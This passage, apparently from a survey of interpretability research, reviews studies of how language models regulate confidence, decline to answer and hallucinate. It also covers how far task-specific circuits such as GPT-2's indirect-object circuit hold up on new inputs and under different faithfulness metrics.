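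Agreement across paraphrases is also not the same as high probability. Saynova and colleagues based their main results on the prompts with the highest probabilities in each group. When they repeated the tracing on low-probability prompts, the last token of the prompt mattered more. They suggest that their measure of confidence may need improvement, or that models may work in a qualitatively different way when probabilities are low. The second explanation would be more serious for the streetlight question, but their data cannot show which is right.

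The shortcut tests miss cases too. They found no shortcut behind 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's confident answers about invented subjects. For instance, the model linked "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. The recall set for GPT-2 XL is also narrow, with 1,322 prompts that paraphrase only 191 facts. All the prompts are in English and cover seven relations, such as birthplace and citizenship.

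All three models are old and small by current standards. Studies of newer models have retested where fact recall happens, which is a separate question from whether guesses take another route. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* and found that in the Qwen-based models, attention in the earliest layers contributed more to recall than the MLPs did. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used causal tracing on four models and again found the main early site in the MLPs at the subject's last token. Early attention was a secondary contributor in Qwen and in Dream, a model initialised from Qwen. The two studies disagree about whether early attention or the MLPs matter more in Qwen, so even the recall mechanism may differ between model families.

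### Neurons and features that adjust confidence

PRISM compares predictions made with more or less certainty. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how one kind of neuron helps regulate that certainty. Entropy neurons, which sit in the last MLP, raise or lower how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens (its entropy), while hardly changing which token is most likely.

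Entropy neurons do this indirectly. Before the model computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by its standard deviation. The matrix that then produces the logits maps certain directions in the residual stream to nearly zero. An entropy neuron writes a large vector along these directions. The vector has little direct effect on the logits, but it increases the standard deviation, so LayerNorm shrinks everything else in the residual stream and all the logits shrink together.

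Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and the entropy is 0.44 nats. If an entropy neuron halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0, the tokens keep the same ranking, but their probabilities become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and the entropy rises to 0.83 nats.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activation and measured how the loss changed, once with LayerNorm's scale free to change and once with it frozen. In GPT-2 small, freezing the scale removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. Direct logit attribution, a common method, counts only what a component adds to the logits directly, so it would miss most of what these entropy neurons do. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, up to Llama 2 with 7 billion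 parameters.

One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small slightly raises the loss when the model is confident and right, but prevents a very large loss when the model is confident and wrong. Someone who examined only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats would only see the neuron make predictions slightly worse. The neuron is also highly active on repeated text, where the model can predict the next token by copying. When Stolfo and colleagues reduced the neuron's activation on repeated text to its usual level, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%.

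They found a second type, token frequency neurons, which push the output towards or away from the frequencies of tokens in the training text. Models tend to fall back on these frequencies when uncertain. One such neuron in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens, because the model otherwise predicts them even more often than they appear in that text.

These mechanisms are compact, but they only adjust the model's confidence. For repeated text, Stolfo and colleagues traced part of the signal for this adjustment to the attention heads that detect repetition. They did not explain how a model determines, in general, when to be less confident.

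Similar parts appear in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger production model that Anthropic released in 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs and often found features in the model's late layers that activate just before a likely token and lower its logit. For example, when the model is about to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", one feature makes "Austin" less likely. The researchers suspect that such features regulate confidence, but they do not know their exact role, why they are so common or why they are prominent only in late layers.

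### How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replies with an apology that it has no definitive record of such a person. Lindsey and colleagues traced the start of this reply to a group of "can't answer" features. The user–assistant conversation format is enough to activate these features, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further.

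If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

The same circuit may explain a naturally occurring error. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model did not have the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

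This account of an unsure response is compact and plausible, and it includes a failure as well as successes. But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have captured only part of the mechanism. The output they explain, a formulaic apology, is also fairly clear-cut. When the same model continues plain text outside the chat format, it simply states that Batkin plays pickleball.

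### Compact findings about hallucination and stated confidence

Work from 2025 and 2026 on hallucination, meaning plausible but false output, also reports small sets of components linked to it. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict from neuron activity whether an answer was false. The classifier used fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in each of six models. On trivia questions, it was right 70 to 84% of the time, compared with 56 to 68% for classifiers using equally small sets of random neurons. This advantage did not always hold on other questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored 43.1% on questions about invented things, compared with 50.6% using random neurons.

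A short list of predictive neurons does not show that the mechanism is small. The classifier's penalty drives most neurons' weights to zero, so when several neurons carry nearly the same signal, the classifier tends to keep one and drop the others. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirms that the method detects false answers, but reports that 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B correlate strongly with others. The selection was only moderately stable when the researchers resampled the data. The signal seems to be spread over many neurons, and the method selects a few of them.

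Other studies examine verbal confidence, the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. This can differ greatly from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A mechanism that produces stated confidence therefore does not necessarily track uncertainty.

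*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 3 27B computes its confidence rating before being asked for one. Information about the answer collects at the line break immediately after the answer, and the model retrieves that information when it has to state a rating. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%.

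The storage place is compact, but the process as a whole is probably more spread out. In one experiment, Kumaran and colleagues removed the information in the answer and restored only the activation at the line break, which recovered part of the stated confidence. They used only high-confidence answers, because low ratings had little room to fall. In another experiment, they blocked the route from the line break to the rating. With a short prompt, this changed the rating's first token in about 21% of cases, against 10% for a control. It had no effect with a longer prompt, perhaps because the information could travel through other tokens. They think storage and retrieval is the main pathway, but say distributed or overlapping circuits may also contribute.

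In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for what makes models state high confidence in wrong answers. They asked two models with about 3 billion parameters each to answer questions, then to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. They replaced each wrong answer with the correct one and measured how the logits of high ratings changed relative to those of low ratings. They searched for a circuit using only the wrong answers where this replacement sharply reduced confidence. They excluded cases where it raised confidence or made little difference, because opposite effects would cancel out in the average.

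In the cases kept for analysis, fewer than 0.6% of the connections between components were enough to reproduce most of the effect, and removing those connections eliminated 74 to 79% of it. Whether this is a small part of the model depends on the unit being counted. In Qwen2.5-3B, nine of the ten highest-ranked components on one dataset were entire MLP blocks, a quarter of all the MLP blocks in the model.

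The circuit also does not detect errors. Replacing the model's answer with another wrong but plausible one lowered confidence almost as much as replacing it with the correct one, so the circuit seems to support whatever answer the model has given. Adjusting the circuit's main components brought stated confidence closer to accuracy on the full datasets, including questions outside the selected subset. This is some evidence that the circuit matters beyond that subset, although anything that lowers an overconfident model's ratings will tend to improve this match.

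Zhao and colleagues then ran the same search on the excluded cases in which the correct answer had raised confidence. The circuit they found consisted largely of attention heads and shared none of the first circuit's ten main components. They had expected an opposite effect to involve a different circuit, and they take the mismatch as a sign that the first circuit is specific to overconfidence. A researcher who kept the other set of wrong answers would therefore have reported a different mechanism for stated confidence in the same model.

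## Task templates, and whether their circuits hold on other inputs

Zhao and colleagues found two very different circuits for stated confidence because they searched two different sets of wrong answers. Most circuit researchers make a comparable choice before they run the model, when they write a template to generate their prompts. They then present the circuit as an account of how the model performs a task, although they have only seen it work on sentences the template can produce. Several teams have since changed the sentences, words or examples to test how much of the account still holds.

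### How researchers build a template dataset

A template is a sentence frame with gaps that a script fills with random words. In the Mary and John templates, the repeated name is always at a known position, so researchers can average or patch activations there across thousands of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged activations only within each of their 15 frames, because a position that holds a verb in one frame may hold a name in another. Aligning positions is much harder in long documents, and template prompts tend to be short. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used prompts of only four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =".

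The right answer is usually a single token, so that one logit can serve as the score. Nikankin and colleagues therefore used only numbers that each model represents as one token, which in Llama 3 8B means numbers up to 1,000. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied multiple-choice questions and worded the end of each prompt so that the model would not split its probability between near-identical versions of the answer letter. This format excludes summaries, explanations and plans, which have no single right token.

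Each prompt also has a partner, called the counterfactual prompt, which differs in whatever the researcher wants to study. For the Mary and John sentence, it might be a version with three different names. Patching between the two prompts reveals only the components that behave differently on them. Both prompts call for a name after "gave a drink to", so the comparison misses any component that makes names likely in general. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces one name with a random one, researchers are studying how the model prefers the right name to a random name, rather than how it produces the right name at all.

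The score can remove shared behaviour too. Lieberum and colleagues took each component's effect on the logits of A, B, C and D and subtracted the average of the four. Suppose one head adds 2 to all four logits, and another adds 2 only to C, the right answer. After the subtraction, the first head's effect on C is 0 and the second head's is 1.5. The analysis therefore leaves out the first head, even though it may be the reason the model answers with a letter at all. Lieberum and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to know how the model chooses between the letters.

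Many researchers also drop the prompts that the model gets wrong. Nikankin and colleagues did so to reduce noise, as did Mueller and colleagues in one of their benchmark's two parts, though not necessarily for the same reason. Whether an answer counts as wrong depends on the dataset and the scoring. GPT-2 small's accuracy on the Mary and John task is 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' data, where the right name only has to be more likely than the wrong one. It is 92% in MIB, where the right name has to be the most likely of all tokens, and 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*.

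### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads in their circuit into seven classes. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they work as follows:

| Class | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
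| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went", using the copied information |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are knocked out |

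The S-inhibition heads pass on the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated their effects using prompts in which one was correct and the other reversed, and found that the position matters more.

In the full model, the right name's logit averages 3.56 higher than the wrong one's. With only the circuit's heads intact, the gap is 87% as large. Knocking out all three name movers reduced the gap by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. If a circuit is complete, removing the same heads from it and from the full model should do similar damage to both. Wang and colleagues searched for exceptions and found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's logit gap and the model's up to 3.09 apart. So even on the template's sentences, the model can use parts that the circuit lacks.

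### Sentences in which both names repeat

The circuit's three steps amount to crossing out any name that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked the model by adding a sentence that mentions Mary again, so that both names occur twice and the procedure has no answer. On such prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues had used the circuit to find a real weakness, but the model still preferred the right name on 77% of the prompts that the procedure cannot solve.

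Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit itself on such prompts. They inserted "Mary was happy" before the last clause, and in a harder version added "Mary sat on a bench" as well. They generated 200 prompts of each type and measured how far the logit of "Mary" exceeded that of "John":

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
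|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the new prompts, the original circuit scored higher than the model it is supposed to explain. Its faithfulness, which is the circuit's score divided by the model's and should ideally be 1, was 1.29 and 2.59.

Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the faithfulness test, which ablates every path outside the circuit. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a path into the duplicate-token heads. The second "Mary" would otherwise compete with it, but the test ablates its paths, so the circuit always marks "John" as the name to avoid. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads splits its attention about equally between the two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues call this artefact "S2 Hacking", after the label for the second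 "John".

They then repeated the original search on the new prompts, which found the same 26 heads and added only 10 or 20 connections to the original 110, leading from the extra occurrences of "Mary". The extended circuits recovered a little under 80% of the model's score. The components therefore carried over well to the new prompts, but the three-step procedure did not. It is still unclear how the model chooses which repeated name to avoid. One previous-token head mostly attends to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the right answer.

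### Words that researchers treat as filler

These variants changed the names but not the objects or places, because the procedure does not use them. Two studies suggest that the model does use the object.

For three published circuits, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which circuit and model disagree most. Besides the Mary and John circuit, they tested one for completing a year range with a later year and one for listing the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. They measured disagreement by the KL divergence, which covers every possible next token t and not just two names:

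D = Σ_t p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) )

Here p is the model's probability and q is the circuit's, and D is 0 if the two agree exactly. For each task, pairing each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 counterfactual prompts gave a million pairs.

| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
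| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst pairs for the Mary and John circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers speculate that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Seven of the ten worst Python pairs shared the same counterfactual prompt, which had a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" although the original prompt did not contain it. The later-year circuit held up best and agreed with the model's top prediction even in its ten worst cases.

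This test was harder than the one the circuits' discoverers used. Their counterfactual prompts for the Mary and John task kept the same object and place, whereas here a prompt about a drink could have a counterfactual about a necklace. Some of the divergence therefore comes from information about the wrong object, which enters through the replaced activations. That information could change the output only if components outside the circuit carry it, so the result is still evidence against the circuit as a full account of the model's predictions. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about how the model chooses between two names. The dataset also had only eight objects, too few to establish much about romance.

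Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested that narrower claim on the 884 prompts out of 100,000 that GPT-2 small gets wrong. When they set the model's other heads to averages, the 26-head circuit made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of its errors. Choosing between the two names at random would match half of the errors. The circuit does worse because it usually gives the right name where the model gives the wrong one. Circuits from three automated methods matched between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors, even though those methods are designed to reproduce the model's output rather than the correct answer.

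Zhang and colleagues restored omitted heads at 63 positions and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts. It reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object, which changes how the S-inhibition heads work. Replacing that information with what the heads carry for the word "snack" restored the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The researchers do not know which property of the object matters.

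Models often prefer their wrong answers by only a small margin, which makes those answers hard for any circuit to match. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that the model had preferred by equally small margins. On some multiple-choice tasks, this narrowed or even reversed the gap between how often circuits matched correct answers and how often they matched errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on difficult science questions, one circuit matched 80.0% of all correct answers, 54.9% of errors and 46.7% of the small-margin correct answers. On the Mary and John task, the gap remained for every circuit they tested.

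Even when the data used to find a circuit includes errors, the circuit can still match the model's correct answers more often than its wrong ones. For Gemma 2 2B on the difficult science questions, 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors, yet the circuit, with 1% of the model's connections, matched 80.3% of correct answers and 54.4% of wrong ones.

### New answer labels in Chinchilla

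Lieberum and colleagues studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They used questions from six topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. They examined how the model finds the letter that matches the answer, not how it knows the answer. The 7-billion-parameter version largely lacks this skill, scoring 26% when it has to give the letter, about the same as guessing, and 32% when researchers score the text of the answers instead.

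Forty-five components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, account for 80% of the direct effect in favour of the right letter. Patching all of them together recovered most of the model's performance on these topics. These include the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output. Other heads appear to pass them information about which option is right.

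An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries and keys of the correct letter heads to three dimensions without losing performance. They guessed that these dimensions encode an item's place in a list, such as "third option", and changed the prompts to test this.

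Removing the introductory line or changing the separators between options made no significant difference. With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to half of the loss. The keys and queries still pointed in roughly the same directions, but they stood out less from the average. The heads therefore seem to represent both a general position in a list and something specific to A, B, C and D.

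With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correct letter heads did not seem to contribute. Chinchilla also did badly on these prompts, so the experiment does not show that another mechanism took over. But it does limit how broadly the heads can be described, because someone who knew only the results for lettered options might have expected the heads to work for any list.

### Swapping equivalent examples

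A circuit may also depend on which examples researchers happen to draw from a template. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) write that replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and they describe this as a general weakness of circuit discovery in language and image models. They cite 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues, in which a standard method's circuits changed markedly when the prompts were paraphrased.

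Their remedy can be added to any discovery method. It deletes each example from the dataset with a fixed probability p, runs the method on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. If a component appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits, it is certified as part of the circuit. If it is absent from more than that share, it is certified as outside. For everything in between, the procedure abstains, and the final circuit leaves those components out. These decisions then provably stay the same for up to r changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example:

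r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

For the Mary and John task, Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts, with p = 0.95 and τ = 0.9. This gives log 0.6 / log 0.95 ≈ 9.96, so r = 9. With 99.9% confidence, replacing any nine of the 100 prompts would leave every certified decision unchanged. They got larger guarantees by deleting more prompts. For the later-year task they used p = 0.99, which gives r = 50 but leaves an average of one prompt per run.

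The guarantee covers only whether a component is in or out of the circuit, not whether the circuit is faithful to the model. It no longer applies if the whole dataset is replaced, for instance with 100 paraphrases. Anani and colleagues did test their circuits on altered prompts, but those results are measurements without a guarantee.

On ordinary Mary and John prompts, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of GPT-2 small's connections, compared with 30% for the uncertified one. On prompts with distracting clauses, the best certified circuit needed 48.7% of the connections and the best uncertified one needed 80%. In a harder variant with longer distractions, the full model was right 79% of the time and the certified circuit was right 91%. Anani and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it is if the aim is to isolate whatever produces right answers. But a circuit that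 avoids the model's mistakes is a flawed explanation of the model, with the same fault that Nainani and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found.

Abstention has a similar drawback. It will tend to leave out components that matter for only a few of the prompts, because they will appear in only some of the runs. In image models, though, many of the components it removed responded to things that merely accompany the object, such as wrists in pictures of digital watches.

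### Components that recur across tasks

Some components appear in the circuits for more than one task, so studying a few easy tasks may reveal something about the rest. The best-known example is induction heads, which researchers first described as a means of continuing repeated text. Wang and colleagues then found them in the Mary and John circuit, where they instead signal the position of the first "John". A component's known function may therefore not carry over to a new task.

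In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the whole circuits for two tasks. They first found the Mary and John circuit again, with small differences, in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model. They then traced the circuit for a second task, in which the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. Of the 32 heads most important to either task, 25 (78%) were important to both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy an item from a list. The main difference is in the middle of the circuit, where the colour task uses heads that point towards the right item instead of heads that point away from the wrong one.

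GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. The S-inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make this part of the network behave as it does in the Mary and John task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as expected from the original circuit. This is unusually strong evidence for reuse, because what was learned from an easy task explained most of the failures on a harder one.

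But Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because they expected it to need similar steps, and both tasks end by copying a word from the prompt. They also note that the later-year circuit shares essentially nothing with the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from this literature that researchers should not assume either that a circuit will be reused in a new setting or that it won't be. Its experiments found that symbolic and plain-language versions of a task reused some of the same heads. Since both versions ended in a yes or no, those heads might only have been producing the answer.

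### Arithmetic by many small rules

Arithmetic is one of the most clear-cut tasks, but Nikankin and colleagues found that four language models with between 6 and 70 billion parameters do not use the familiar algorithm for it. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. This circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance on prompts the model answers correctly.

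Nikankin and colleagues then examined individual neurons in those MLPs. One neuron is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or falls within some interval. For "226 − 68 =", several such neurons each add a little to the logit of 158, and together they make it the top prediction. They call this a "bag of heuristics".

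For each operator, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for high faithfulness. Of these 3,200 neurons, 91% matched a type of rule the researchers had defined. Knocking out all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the relevant prompts from about 95% by an average of only 29 percentage points, because other rules still supported the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues call the set sparse because it contains only about 1.5% of the neurons in those layers. The computation is still diffuse in the sense that no short list of components with distinct jobs explains an answer, as the 26 heads partly do for indirect objects. But a single prompt depends on far fewer than 3,200 neurons. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, knocking out 25 well-chosen neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

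The circuit was found using only correct answers, but the paper also examines errors. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the prompts the model got wrong had more matching rules on average, but those rules added slightly less to the correct answer's logit. Unlike in the Mary and John task, the mechanism found on correct answers seems to at least partly explain the errors.

### Much-studied and unstudied tasks

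Mueller and colleagues built MIB partly out of concern that researchers were refining their methods on a narrow set of tasks. They chose indirect objects and arithmetic because researchers had studied both extensively, and two multiple-choice tasks because researchers had studied them less. One uses made-up questions whose answers are in the prompt, such as the colour of a box. The other is ARC, a set of school science questions divided into easy and challenging parts. Both multiple-choice tasks are still clear-cut, since each question has four options and the answer is a single letter.

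The first part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. Each method proposes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The score is the average distance between the circuits' faithfulness and the ideal value of 1, so 0 is best, and randomly chosen circuits score about 0.7. The method that did best overall gave these results:

| Task | Previous research | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
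|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Extensive | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Arithmetic | Extensive | Not tested | 0.00 |
| Made-up multiple choice | Little | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| ARC, easy | None | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| ARC, challenging | None | Not tested | 0.22 |

In Llama, the method did clearly worse on the new tasks, though still far better than chance. In Gemma, there was hardly any difference. The gap in Llama could mean that methods suit the tasks researchers developed them on, or that science questions involve more of the model. For the made-up questions, the small dataset of 260 examples may also have contributed to the gap.

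In the second part of the benchmark, the researcher first writes down an algorithm with a named variable, such as whether to carry a 1 in an addition, and then looks for features in the model that hold its value. To test these features, they replace their values with those from another prompt and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. With the best method and layer, the variable for the correct option's position in the list passed 93 to 96% of tests on the made-up questions and 84 to 88% on the easy science questions. The carry variable passed 66% in Llama and 37% in Gemma, which Mueller and colleagues consider no better than chance.

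The poor result for arithmetic fits the bag of heuristics, since a model that adds numbers by combining many small rules may have no single place where it stores the carried 1. But Mueller and colleagues searched only two token positions, so the carried 1 could be stored elsewhere in the model.

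## How averages and strongest examples hide unusual cases

Most of the circuit results described so far are averages over hundreds or thousands of prompts. An average can hide prompts on which the circuit fails, just as the average over Saynova and colleagues' mixed sample hid the difference between recall and guessing. Researchers who label features rely on the few inputs that activate a feature most strongly, which may not resemble the other inputs that activate it. Averages and strongest examples can both mislead even when the dataset is fair.

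### How a circuit can score 90% and fail on some prompts

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the Mary and John circuit is a ratio of two averages. Let M(x) be the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one in the full model on prompt x, and let C(x) be the same difference when only the circuit is intact. Then:

faithfulness = average of C(x) / average of M(x)

Suppose a researcher tests a circuit on 100 prompts and gets these invented results:

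| Prompts | Full model, M(x) | Circuit, C(x) | C(x) / M(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 100% |
| 8 | 4.0 | −1.2 | −30% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,000% |

The averages are 3.81 for the model and 3.43 for the circuit, so faithfulness is 90%. But on eight prompts the circuit scores the wrong name higher, while the model scores the right one clearly higher. Calculating the percentage for each prompt and averaging those instead gives 135%. The last five prompts cause most of this increase, although the circuit differs from the model by only 0.9 on them, compared with 5.2 on the eight failures.

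Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tried both calculations on the real circuit, and averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores. Scores also varied between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent. When John is the one giving something away, the circuit did systematically better on sentences that begin "When John and Mary" than on those that begin "When Mary and John". They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

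In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) say they think most of the extreme scores are harmless. They traced these scores to prompts like the last five in the table, where the model barely prefers either answer and the formula divides by a number close to zero. On one prompt about whether a verb should be singular or plural, a circuit with 31 connections had a faithfulness score 0.267 away from the ideal of 1. Adding connections should have improved the score, but it ended up about 80 away. When they measured the distance between circuit and model without dividing, the prompts with extreme scores no longer stood out.

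This probably explains the scores in the tens of thousands, but the average is still misleading, because circuits for the Mary and John task missed the model's errors even when Zhang and colleagues allowed for small margins.

Researchers could report a high percentile of the circuit's error next to its average. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that with 1,049 independently sampled prompts, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 99.5th percentile error is at least as large as the true 99th percentile error. Testing that many prompts is practical, but the result does not limit how large the error can be on the worst 1% of prompts. If a circuit fails on one prompt in 10,000, a sample of this size has a 90% chance of containing no failures.

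### How the ablation changes the score

The score also depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. They can ablate whole components or only particular connections, do this at every token position or only at selected ones, and use different replacement values. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices. Depending on these choices, the Mary and John circuit scored above 100% or below 0%. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections at the specified token positions, which best matches what Wang and colleagues proposed, the median score was well over 100%.

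Some of these differences arise because each type of ablation tests the circuit on a different task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that was written by hand, so its workings are known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about token positions. Replacing that connection's activation with zeros breaks the model, so the connection must be in the circuit. But positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, and the connection can be left out. Both circuits are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

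Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with statistical tests. They examined two circuits in hand-written transformers and four that researchers had discovered in trained ones: the Mary and John circuit, the later-year circuit, the Python documentation circuit and an induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Their three strictest tests ask the following:

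- **Equivalence:** Is the circuit about as likely to outscore the model on a random prompt as the model is to outscore the circuit?
- **Independence:** After researchers remove the circuit, do the scores of what remains tell them nothing about the full model's scores?
- **Minimality:** Does every connection in the circuit matter more than a connection from a randomly added path?

The hand-written circuits did well. Among the discovered ones, the induction circuit passed the tests for independence and minimality, the Python circuit passed only the test for minimality, and the other two passed no tests. The induction and Python circuits both came from toy models. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the later-year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the Mary and John circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

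All four circuits failed the equivalence test, but that is less damning than it sounds, because a circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail despite having no unusual cases. The test would also pass a circuit whose scores were far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest. Shi and colleagues also found that the discovered circuits are much better than chance. The Mary and John and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model.

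### Whether a task has one circuit

Researchers also use averages earlier, when they decide which parts belong in the circuit. Automated methods usually score every part on each prompt, average the scores and keep the highest-scoring parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, instead identified a separate circuit for each prompt and checked how much these circuits had in common.

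They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, a multiple-choice task about colours, and the easy and challenging ARC science questions. For each task they used 1,000 prompts to find circuits and 200 others to test them. On every prompt they kept the 10% of parts with the highest estimated effect, then defined the task's circuit as the parts kept on at least half of the prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons.

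They measured consistency as the share of a prompt's own circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. They measured specificity as the drop in a task's accuracy after removing its own circuit, minus the average drop after removing each of the other five tasks' circuits. A result near zero means that removing another task's circuit hurts accuracy about as much, on average, as removing the task's own. They estimated the effects with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both avoid patching every part separately.

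| Parts | Method | Median consistency | Specificity, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

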